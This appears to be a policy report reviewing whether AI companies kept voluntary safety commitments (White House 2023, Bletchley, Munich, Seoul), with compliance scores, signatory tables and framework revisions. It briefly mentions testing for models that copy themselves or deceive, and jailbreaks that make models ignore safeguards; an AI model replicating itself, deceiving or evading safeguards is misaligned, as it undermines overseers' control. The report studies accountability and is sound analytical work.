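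Open weights make some promises harder to keep. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do neither once people have copied the weights. Canada's code handles this by making a system's operator, rather than its developer, responsible for monitoring it in use. An open-weight model could have thousands of operators, most of which will never have heard of the code.

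Outsiders can test an open-weight model after its release without the developer's agreement. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 although DeepSeek had not signed anything with it. A missing signature therefore matters less for testing after release than it would for a closed model. It still matters for testing before release, which is the only kind that could keep a dangerous model's weights from becoming public.

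The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer of smaller open models may therefore not need the code's standard form, so it gains less by signing than a closed competitor of the same size.

### Smaller and newer companies

Small companies are willing to sign voluntary commitments. Pleias, Dweve and Open Hippo have signed the EU code, and small consultancies have filed reports with the OECD. But the lists include few small or new companies that are trying to build leading models.

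Timing partly explains why some developers have not signed. xAI announced its launch nine days before the first White House commitments in July 2023 and was not among the signatories, but it signed the Seoul commitments ten months later. Apple was the last company to join the White House's 2023 commitments, in July 2024, so developers founded since then had no real opportunity to join them. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two well-funded American start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives in 2024 and 2025, are not listed as signatories of the Seoul commitments or the EU code.

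Lists of signatories also include companies that have become less relevant. Inflection was one of the first seven White House signatories. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It then signed again at Seoul, and it counts as one signature on each list, as OpenAI does. A scheme can therefore cover fewer of the leading developers while its total stays the same, because some signatories fall behind and companies that never signed take their place.

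Later entrants can be major developers. DeepSeek was little known outside China when the Seoul commitments were signed, and Moonshot was barely a year old. A list of twelve leading developers drawn up in May 2024 would probably have left out both and included Inflection or Cohere, both of which signed. Seoul's coverage would then have looked higher than 75 per cent, even though the same companies had signed.

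### What would settle the question of breadth

No host of a scheme in the table regularly publishes which companies it approached, which refused and when. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is well documented only because Meta announced it. A list of invitations would be the most useful of the missing records, because researchers could use it to tell a company that turned a scheme down from one that was never invited, and to check whether hosts approach only companies they expect to agree.

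Hosts could also keep a history of their lists. The OECD comes closest, since each report is dated and stays on the register when a newer one is added. The Commission updates a single list of names, so companies can disappear from it without public explanation. A better register would give the date each company joined or left, the legal entity that signed and the parts it accepted. Naming the legal entity would clear up cases such as X and xAI, and listing the accepted parts would show when a company has signed only one chapter, as xAI did.

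Counting models would be more informative than counting companies, because companies differ so much in how often they release models and how many people use them. Suppose the five of the twelve listed developers that signed the 2026 accord released 30 of the following year's 50 leading models. The accord would cover 42 per cent of the developers but 60 per cent of the models, and perhaps a larger share of use. Similarly, only a minority of the companies invited to join the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals did so, but they produced most of the emissions. To make this calculation for AI, somebody independent would have to maintain a dated list of models above a stated level of ability, including unreleased models that companies use internally.

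For access agreements, outsiders would also need to know which models are covered, and whether the company must offer every new model or may choose which to offer. As long as these terms stay private, the public can count the companies that have agreed to let the government test their models, but not the models the government is entitled to test.

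## Whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of doing a little over half of what they promised. In the first full assessment of the signatories, Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did.

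### What the companies promised

The White House grouped the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. Under safety, companies promised to red-team their models, using their own staff and outside experts. They also promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Under security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees, and to reward outsiders who report faults.

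The other four commitments concern public trust. Companies promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish a report on each major new model. They also agreed to study social harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments that apply to particular models cover only powerful new ones. The September 2023 version compared a new model with the signatory's own best, but the July version compared it with "any currently released models". If "currently" means July 2023, the July commitments cover nearly every leading model since 2024. If it means the date of each new release, they cover only a model that beats all its competitors when it comes out.

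Some commitments are narrower than they first appear. The commitment on model weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it stops applying once a company like Meta publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitment on AI-generated content leaves out text, which can also spread disinformation. They also found nothing on whether outside red-teamers would test the final version of a model or an earlier one.

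The companies intended the promises to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) reported this condition in the July version, and the September text repeats it. Neither version specifies whose regulations count, so a company could argue that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has already replaced some of its promises, though neither law covers all eight.

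In *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, the privacy campaign group EPIC welcomed the commitments but wanted Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules. Without such rules, outsiders had to devise their own test of whether companies kept their word.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Each commitment accounts for two to seven of the study's 30 indicators. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on documents published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. After searching by hand, they used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for documents they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

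The indicator for internal red-teaming illustrates how strict the scoring was. To earn the point, a company had to distinguish its internal red-teaming from red-teaming by outsiders, and the internal work had to cover misuse, societal risks and national security. OpenAI earned it because its report on o1 describes internal red-teaming in all three areas. Salesforce, a business software company, reported 19 internal exercises but did not show that they covered these areas, so it got zero, the same score as a company that reported no red-teaming.

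### The scores

Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 54 per cent in their conference paper's summary, 52 per cent in the summary on the conference website and 53 per cent in a longer version of the paper. The longer version includes the individual judgements, which add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3 per cent. The scores below come from that version.

| Company | Signed | Points out of 30 | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security |
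|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% | 67% | 33% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% | 33% | 67% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
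| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% | 0% | 100% (by default) |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% | 0% | 0% |

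The differences between commitments are even larger than those between most companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% | 8 |
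| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

The average score of 17 per cent for weight security, with eleven companies at zero, includes a zero for Palantir. Elsewhere in the study, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Full marks for Palantir raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero. No company earned all three points based on its own evidence. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

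Companies did best at disclosures that also help them sell or protect their products. All 16 described what their flagship model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and 15 listed uses they prohibit or advise against. But only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five published adversarial testing results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic reported red-teaming for every risk on the White House's list, and only they had a recognised arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Sceptics would expect roughly this pattern, since a company benefits less from publishing its model's dangerous abilities than from advertising the useful ones.

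The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also did better, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. But these comparisons largely overlap, because the first seven were the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average, so being a leading developer probably matters more than signing early.

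Wang and colleagues also accepted Forum membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, so membership itself earned companies two points. Those points can account for at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and the other companies.

### Problems with the scores

The most serious problem is that a lack of published evidence counts as failure, even on commitments for which companies never promised to publish any. Anthropic, for example, had a published policy on managing access to its systems, but the policy did not specifically mention model weights, so Wang and colleagues gave the company zero for restricting access to weights. That score may reflect the policy's wording more than how Anthropic protected its models.

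Wang and colleagues accept that publishing too much about security could help thieves. But they argue that other companies could disclose more without much danger, since at least one company met each indicator on model-weight security. They also think their method is fair because companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. This is a good reason to expect a company to confirm that it has an insider-threat programme, but a score of zero is still not good evidence that the company lacks one.

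Lack of disclosure is a much weaker excuse for low scores on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Eleven companies failed to show safety evaluations that met the study's standard. Some had published weaker ones. Nvidia, for example, reported safety tests of its Nemotron model, but none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Under the White House text, companies may withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose, but they could still report that they had carried out the tests.

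The scoring is sometimes stricter than the promise. Companies promised either to set up rewards for people who report faults or to include AI in an existing reward programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one, as the text allows, got half marks. Giving full marks to the eight companies that did at least one would have raised the average for that commitment from 34 to 50 per cent.

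The indicator for which risks red-teaming covers is similar. In the September text, companies commit to paying attention to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Wang and colleagues required companies to cover the whole list, which includes models that copy themselves. They applied this requirement even to Adobe, whose flagship model only makes images.

The scoring was more generous to companies whose products fell outside a commitment. Eight companies got all four points for marking AI-generated content because their flagship models don't produce sound or images. Together with Palantir's three points for weight security, companies got 35 points for things they did not need to do. Leaving these points out of the scoring lowers the overall average from 53 to about 50 per cent. Palantir's score falls from 47 to 30 per cent, because half of its 14 points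 came this way. Scale AI, which mostly supplies data and testing to other developers, got no such allowance on weight security and scored zero.

At least four of the companies that scored zero for weight security (Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI) publish the weights of the models that Wang and colleagues judged. Public weights need no protection from theft, so these zeros can only concern security before release. A thief could still do harm then, for instance by taking a version from which the company had not yet removed dangerous abilities. But the commitment matters less for these companies than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep the weights of their main models private.

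Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when the companies did other things that worked against them. They did this to treat all companies alike, because the White House had provided so little guidance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A company could therefore earn a point for one good project without showing that children were safer overall.

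Later signatories had less time to act. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain some of its very low score. The September 2023 signatories had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group scored so much higher because of its two-month head start. The scores also depend on which model the researchers assessed. They judged Google on Gemini 1.0, for example, although Google had released newer versions by the end of 2024.

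These problems can push scores up or down. An average near half reasonably summarizes what the companies could show in public, but a difference of a few points between two companies means little. The gap between the scores for public reporting and weight security is also hard to interpret, because companies promised to report publicly but had good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights.

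### What reporters found and what companies answered

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had reviewed the companies' progress earlier, in July 2024, for the first anniversary of the commitments. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, rewarding outside researchers and reporting publicly.

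FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that Heikkilä had also found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats. In the Wang study, the same seven companies averaged only 38 per cent for the security of their weights. Both results can be right because Heikkilä accepted brief answers from companies, while Wang and colleagues required published documents. Companies may have done security work that they mentioned to her but never described in detail, and they may also have given her a flattering account.

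University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok* quotes Merve Hickok, who teaches at the university, as seeing "some good practices towards their own products" from companies in the same review. But she thought they were nowhere near where they needed to be on good governance or the protection of rights. The commitments set a lower standard, so a company could keep all eight and still fall short of hers.

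Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same month, reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mention this by name. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously. That ability could be a step towards self-replication, but this is not the test the commitments describe. The Wang study is consistent with this finding, since neither company earned the point for covering all the listed risks.

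The two sources disagree about whether OpenAI's programme of rewards for people who report faults covered problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that it did not. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks and wrote that it had expanded the programme to include them, but the document they cited dates from 2023. If Stein-Perlman was right about the programme in July 2024, OpenAI should probably have lost at least one of those points. He also said that Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that met the commitment's wording but left out jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

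Stein-Perlman judged that, overall, most companies technically met most of the commitments, though often weakly. This sounds more favourable than Wang and colleagues' average of 53 per cent, but he asked whether a company's conduct could fit some reading of a vague promise, while they asked whether its documents met a definite standard.

The commitment on red-teaming sets no minimum length for testing and does not bar a company from releasing a model that does badly. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If true, this was poor practice, but it did not clearly break the commitment.

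The companies themselves were more positive. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reported that American developers said they were working to fulfil the commitments and sharing information with the government and the public. At the same time, former employees and board members of some of these companies were warning lawmakers.

Companies gave more detailed answers to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. In December 2024 it asked companies that had signed the White House commitments and the Munich elections accord what they had done about each. Amazon (2025) answered that it had tested its Nova models extensively in-house and had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and for deception by models. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon a zero for external red-teaming because they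 recorded no evidence of it. The zero clearly does not mean that none took place, since they noted under a different indicator that Amazon's technical report mentioned some without giving results.

Amazon's answer on security was less useful. It described how Amazon encrypts customers' data and lets them connect privately to its models, but the commitment concerns theft of the models themselves.

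Google addressed the White House commitments one by one. On red-teaming, it listed continuing tests for misuse, social risks and national security, a new team for harmful content, and a $10 million research fund shared with other companies and donors, but it gave no results. On the security of model weights, it cited its general framework for securing AI and its central security teams. On marking AI-generated content, it went beyond its promise by extending its watermarking tool to text.

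Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' public claims. Meta counted the material it publishes about its models as sharing information, but the researchers gave points on that commitment only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting faults but did not state that these covered its AI systems. In both cases, the company and the researchers agreed on the facts but interpreted the commitment differently.

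Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies only on the Munich accord, so it does not settle these disagreements about the White House commitments. Its method also had a familiar weakness. According to Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the center accepted companies' claims as true and gave nearly two-thirds of its lowest ratings to companies that had simply not sent a report.

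### After the change of administration

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to the Biden administration. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI and Amazon said they looked forward to working with policymakers but did not explicitly renew the promises. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

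IBM answered that it supported transparent AI but opposed "mandatory third-party audits" and what it considered unscientific discussions of existential risk. None of the six highest-scoring companies in the Wang study gave FedScoop a clear yes. Companies may have wanted to avoid praising Biden's policies just before Trump took office, so their caution is weak evidence that they planned to do less.

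Experts who spoke to FedScoop disagreed about what would happen next. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected federal pressure on companies to ease and safety to become a lower priority. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America expected companies to face less pressure to disclose how they train their models and assess their risks. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would keep investing in most of the same work, because the standards behind the commitments were not changing much.

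The commitments remained in place after Biden's executive order on AI ended, but in March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed references to them from its website. Anthropic responded that it was still committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Wang and colleagues later praised an Anthropic web page that lists every voluntary commitment the company has made and links each one to what the company has done.

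The removal was not a breach, since no commitment required Anthropic to keep such a page. But it made compliance harder to check for a while, and Anthropic explained it publicly only after outsiders noticed. Anthropic has one of the best records on disclosure, so if it could take down this information without telling anyone, other companies could too.

The Wang study cannot show whether companies did less after Trump took office, because its evidence stops three weeks earlier. To make a comparison, someone would have to score later documents with the same rubric. Lower scores would still be ambiguous, since companies might have cut safety work or only stopped writing about it.

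### What the promises caused

Companies were already doing some of what they promised in July 2023. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described tests by outside experts and an early check on whether the model could copy itself. In April, the company began offering rewards to people who found faults in its systems. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had started in 2014. These practices can count as compliance even though the commitments did not cause them.

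Scale AI and Stability AI each earned their only point for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at a hacker conference in August 2023. Both companies signed the commitments a month later. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, also took part but never signed the commitments.

The point for joining a forum on safety standards is also weak evidence that the commitments had an effect. All 16 signatories earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but more than 200 organisations joined that consortium in February 2024, including banks and universities that had not signed the commitments. Apple also joined then, five months before it signed.

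Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announced the first commitments. The companies had just promised to establish or join such a forum, so the White House talks may have prompted it or at least sped it up. But they could hardly have created an industry body in five days, so they must have been planning it before they signed. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024.

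The commitments are more likely to have affected how companies mark AI-generated content. After signing, Google joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that sets standards for labelling digital content. Amazon joined in 2024, and OpenAI also became a member. However, the major elections of 2024 and the promise companies made at Munich to work on deceptive content may also have encouraged this. Arm, a chip designer that signed the Munich accord but not the White House commitments, told the Brennan Center that it was working with the same coalition. Adobe had been developing such labels for years before it signed either agreement.

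Sharing information with the government took longer. OpenAI and Anthropic met this commitment through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, reached 13 months after they signed the commitments. The institute did not exist in July 2023, so companies at first had nowhere obvious to send sensitive findings about their models. The promise may have made the agreements easier to negotiate, but the government also had to create an organisation to request and receive the information. The other 14 signatories made the same promise but, on the public evidence, had no such agreement by the end of 2024.

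The commitments may have most clearly affected what companies wrote about themselves. FedScoop saw some evidence that they had pushed companies to be open about their progress, citing updates from Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024. Salesforce reported it had improved its red-teaming and reduced toxic output from one feature. But FedScoop cautioned that companies might have done the underlying work anyway. Trivedi said the commitments were broad and not "game-changing".

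Comparing signatories with developers that did not sign would best show whether signing made a difference, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. xAI would be a good candidate because it built frontier models without signing, though FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether the White House had ever asked it to. If xAI scored 60 per cent on the same rubric, that would suggest signing mattered little. A score of 20 per cent could mean that signing helped, or that companies that already cared about safety were more willing to sign.

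Apple is the closest to a non-signatory in the existing data, because it had so little time to act after signing. It earned four points, for joining the consortium, describing its models' capabilities, doing safety research and protecting privacy. It had joined the consortium before it signed, and had long advertised its work on privacy. Its score suggests that a large technology company could earn about 13 per cent with little help from the commitments. But Apple was late to generative AI, so its score is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would have done without signing.

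### What would settle compliance

Wang and colleagues want governments to define each promise precisely and to state what evidence would show that a company kept it. They also want promises that suit what each company does. The White House tailored its 2024 commitments on sexual images made with AI more closely, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. For general safety commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did and what it changed.

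A report like that would help only if an outsider could check it. For red-teaming, the company could give an auditor a dated record of who tested the model, which version they examined, what access they had, what they found, and what the company did about the findings before release. The auditor could then confirm that the tests took place without publishing instructions for misusing the model.

An auditor could check weight security by comparing the list of people who can reach the weights with the list of those whose jobs require it. The auditor could also check that the insider-threat programme exists and covers the right systems, then publish only whether the company passed. For information sharing, CAISI could publish how many reports each company sent it each year but keep their contents secret. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of future election accords pay into a common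 fund for independent audits, which would stop each company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

Audits would show whether companies kept their promises, but not whether the promises changed what the companies did. To measure that, researchers would need to score the signatories on documents from before July 2023 and again on later ones. They would also need to score developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, in the same way.

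## Whether companies kept later promises, from Bletchley and Munich to Seoul

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and that number has not changed since about a month after the February 2025 deadline. Several of the twelve have since weakened theirs. The earlier pledges at Bletchley Park and Munich set no deadline and required no particular document, so it is harder to tell whether companies kept them.

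### Government testing after Bletchley

At the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that leading developers and a group of governments had agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement did not specify which models a developer had to offer, how long the testers would get, or whether a bad result should delay a release. In June 2023, Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models.

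Politico reported in April 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute had received little of this access. Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before release, but OpenAI and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. The institute published its first results that May, from tests of five models that were already public.

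Access improved later in the year, when the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By then both developers had signed testing agreements with the American institute, which may explain the improved access better than anything agreed at Bletchley. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported at the end of 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. That total does not show how many developers offered their models before release, or how many models the institute did not test.

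A model tested before release may already be in wide use inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. This did not break the Bletchley agreement, which concerned release, but a model that can write code or run experiments may cause harm inside a company before it is released.

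### Election content after Munich

The Munich accord of February 2024 covered AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates say or do, or that mislead people about how to vote. Signatories promised to develop tools such as watermarks, look for deceptive content on their platforms, respond to it and tell the public about their policies. They did not promise to remove all deceptive content. Each company would manage the risks "in line with their own policies and practices", so a company with weak policies could keep the promise by following them.

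Senator Mark Warner asked the signatories in May 2024 what they had done, and the Brennan Center asked again that December. Google answered that it had restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer, tested those restrictions, and required advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election ads. Amazon described invisible watermarks in its Nova image and video models, but announced those models only after most of the year's major elections. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, referred the Center to an update it had published in October.

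The Brennan Center relied on these accounts and gave most of its lowest ratings to companies that sent none, so the ratings mainly measure openness. They are much weaker evidence of how well companies dealt with fake content, because a company could have removed thousands of fakes without reporting it, or sent a good report after removing very few. To compare the companies' handling of fakes, the Center would have needed to know how many deceptive items each platform found and how quickly it acted, but the accord did not require companies to publish those figures.

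### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each signatory had to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the text that the UK government published, a company also had to explain how it chose its thresholds, describe how it would keep risks below them, and give examples of situations that would cross them.

Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said governments would have to back it with regulation.

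The promise is weaker than it sounds, partly because companies choose their own thresholds. The text also allows their "approaches" to evolve if they publicly explain why, and it counts the promise not to develop or deploy among those approaches. On a literal reading, a company could drop that promise, give its reasons and still comply. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company behind the leaders could argue that the promise doesn't apply to its models.

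### Who published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before they signed the Seoul commitments. METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says the commitments drew on these three documents. The companies had therefore already done most of what they promised.

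Four more companies joined the original 16 just before the deadline: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 7 February 2025). The table combines two versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one from about a month after the deadline and one from December 2025, with evidence from 2026.

| What the company published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed policy before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
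| A framework by about March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | 8 |
| A draft by the deadline and a full version in August 2025 | xAI | 1 |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Both versions of the list include the same twelve companies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of these frameworks, also found that twelve developers had published one by September 2026. No signatory that missed the deadline by more than about a month has since published its first framework.

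The deadline seems to have changed what some companies did. Of the 13 original signatories without a detailed policy at the time of Seoul, six had a finished framework by about March 2025 and xAI had a draft. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February. Some companies might have written a framework anyway to prepare for the EU's AI Act, but the timing is hard to explain without the Seoul promise. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the record of the 2023 White House commitments, though it only concerns publishing a document, not making models safer.

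None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that this was not a specifically Chinese problem, since five of the eight companies that had failed to publish were from elsewhere. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a puzzling case. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, praised the Seoul commitments when the company signed, and later supported a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The company also answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey but still had no framework. Meanwhile the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed at Seoul, published a detailed one with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

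Mistral is the most prominent Western company without a framework. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it objected to its low grade from the Future of Life Institute, saying that customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, whereas a handful of closed companies decide in private what is safe. This is a reasonable argument for open models, but it does not explain why Mistral has no framework. Since Mistral cannot recall a model after release, it has more reason than a closed competitor to decide in advance which test results would stop a release.

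### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish a framework on time and still leave out promised content. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that ten of them, including Meta, had failed to meet every part of the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. Nine had thresholds based on a model's capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those six are 30 per cent of the signatories, whereas 60 per cent had published a framework.

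This count may be slightly harsh, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. But it is also generous, because METR recorded whether a condition was present, not whether it would stop anything. For example, METR credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release.

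There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had implemented most of their policies. The institute listed OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs, more than a year after the deadline. No independent auditor had confirmed any of these descriptions.

### Two disputes over lateness

xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline. The draft applied to future models, not the ones xAI was already selling, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had let that date pass without comment. The full version appeared on 20 August, more than six months after the deadline.

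xAI therefore missed both the Seoul deadline, unless a draft counts, and one that it had set itself. The delay mattered because it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in July. The draft may have guided xAI's testing of Grok 4, but it was not yet a policy that outsiders could hold the company to.

The dispute about Google concerned its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, until about three weeks later. A fuller version followed at the end of April. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

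In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The text gives each side some support. Signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline for the report. Google could therefore comply by testing first and publishing later. Calling the release experimental is a weaker defence, because the public could already use the model and the label would not have reduced any danger to them. The delay was poor practice because it prevented outsiders from checking the tests when the information was most useful, but Google did not clearly break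 its promise.

### The July 2026 report on weakened pledges

On 7 July 2026 the public radio programme Here & Now reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) was based on the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

The institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five completed. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

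The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop on their own if a model neared a danger threshold. Some had made their precautions depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

As Axios noted, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so other experts might have given higher grades. The finding about the pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

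### How the frameworks changed

Zhu made that comparison for 710 commitments, tracing them through twelve revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how firmly the company promised to act. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

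The figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, the share of material changes that weakened or removed something falls to about 48 per cent. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. But a new promise to write a report may not make up for the loss of a promise to stop, so neither percentage measures how much protection the frameworks offer overall.

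Claude models did much of the coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases himself. No second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50, they also found that most changes were weakenings. The study is good evidence of the general direction of change, but less reliable on exactly how many changes the companies announced.

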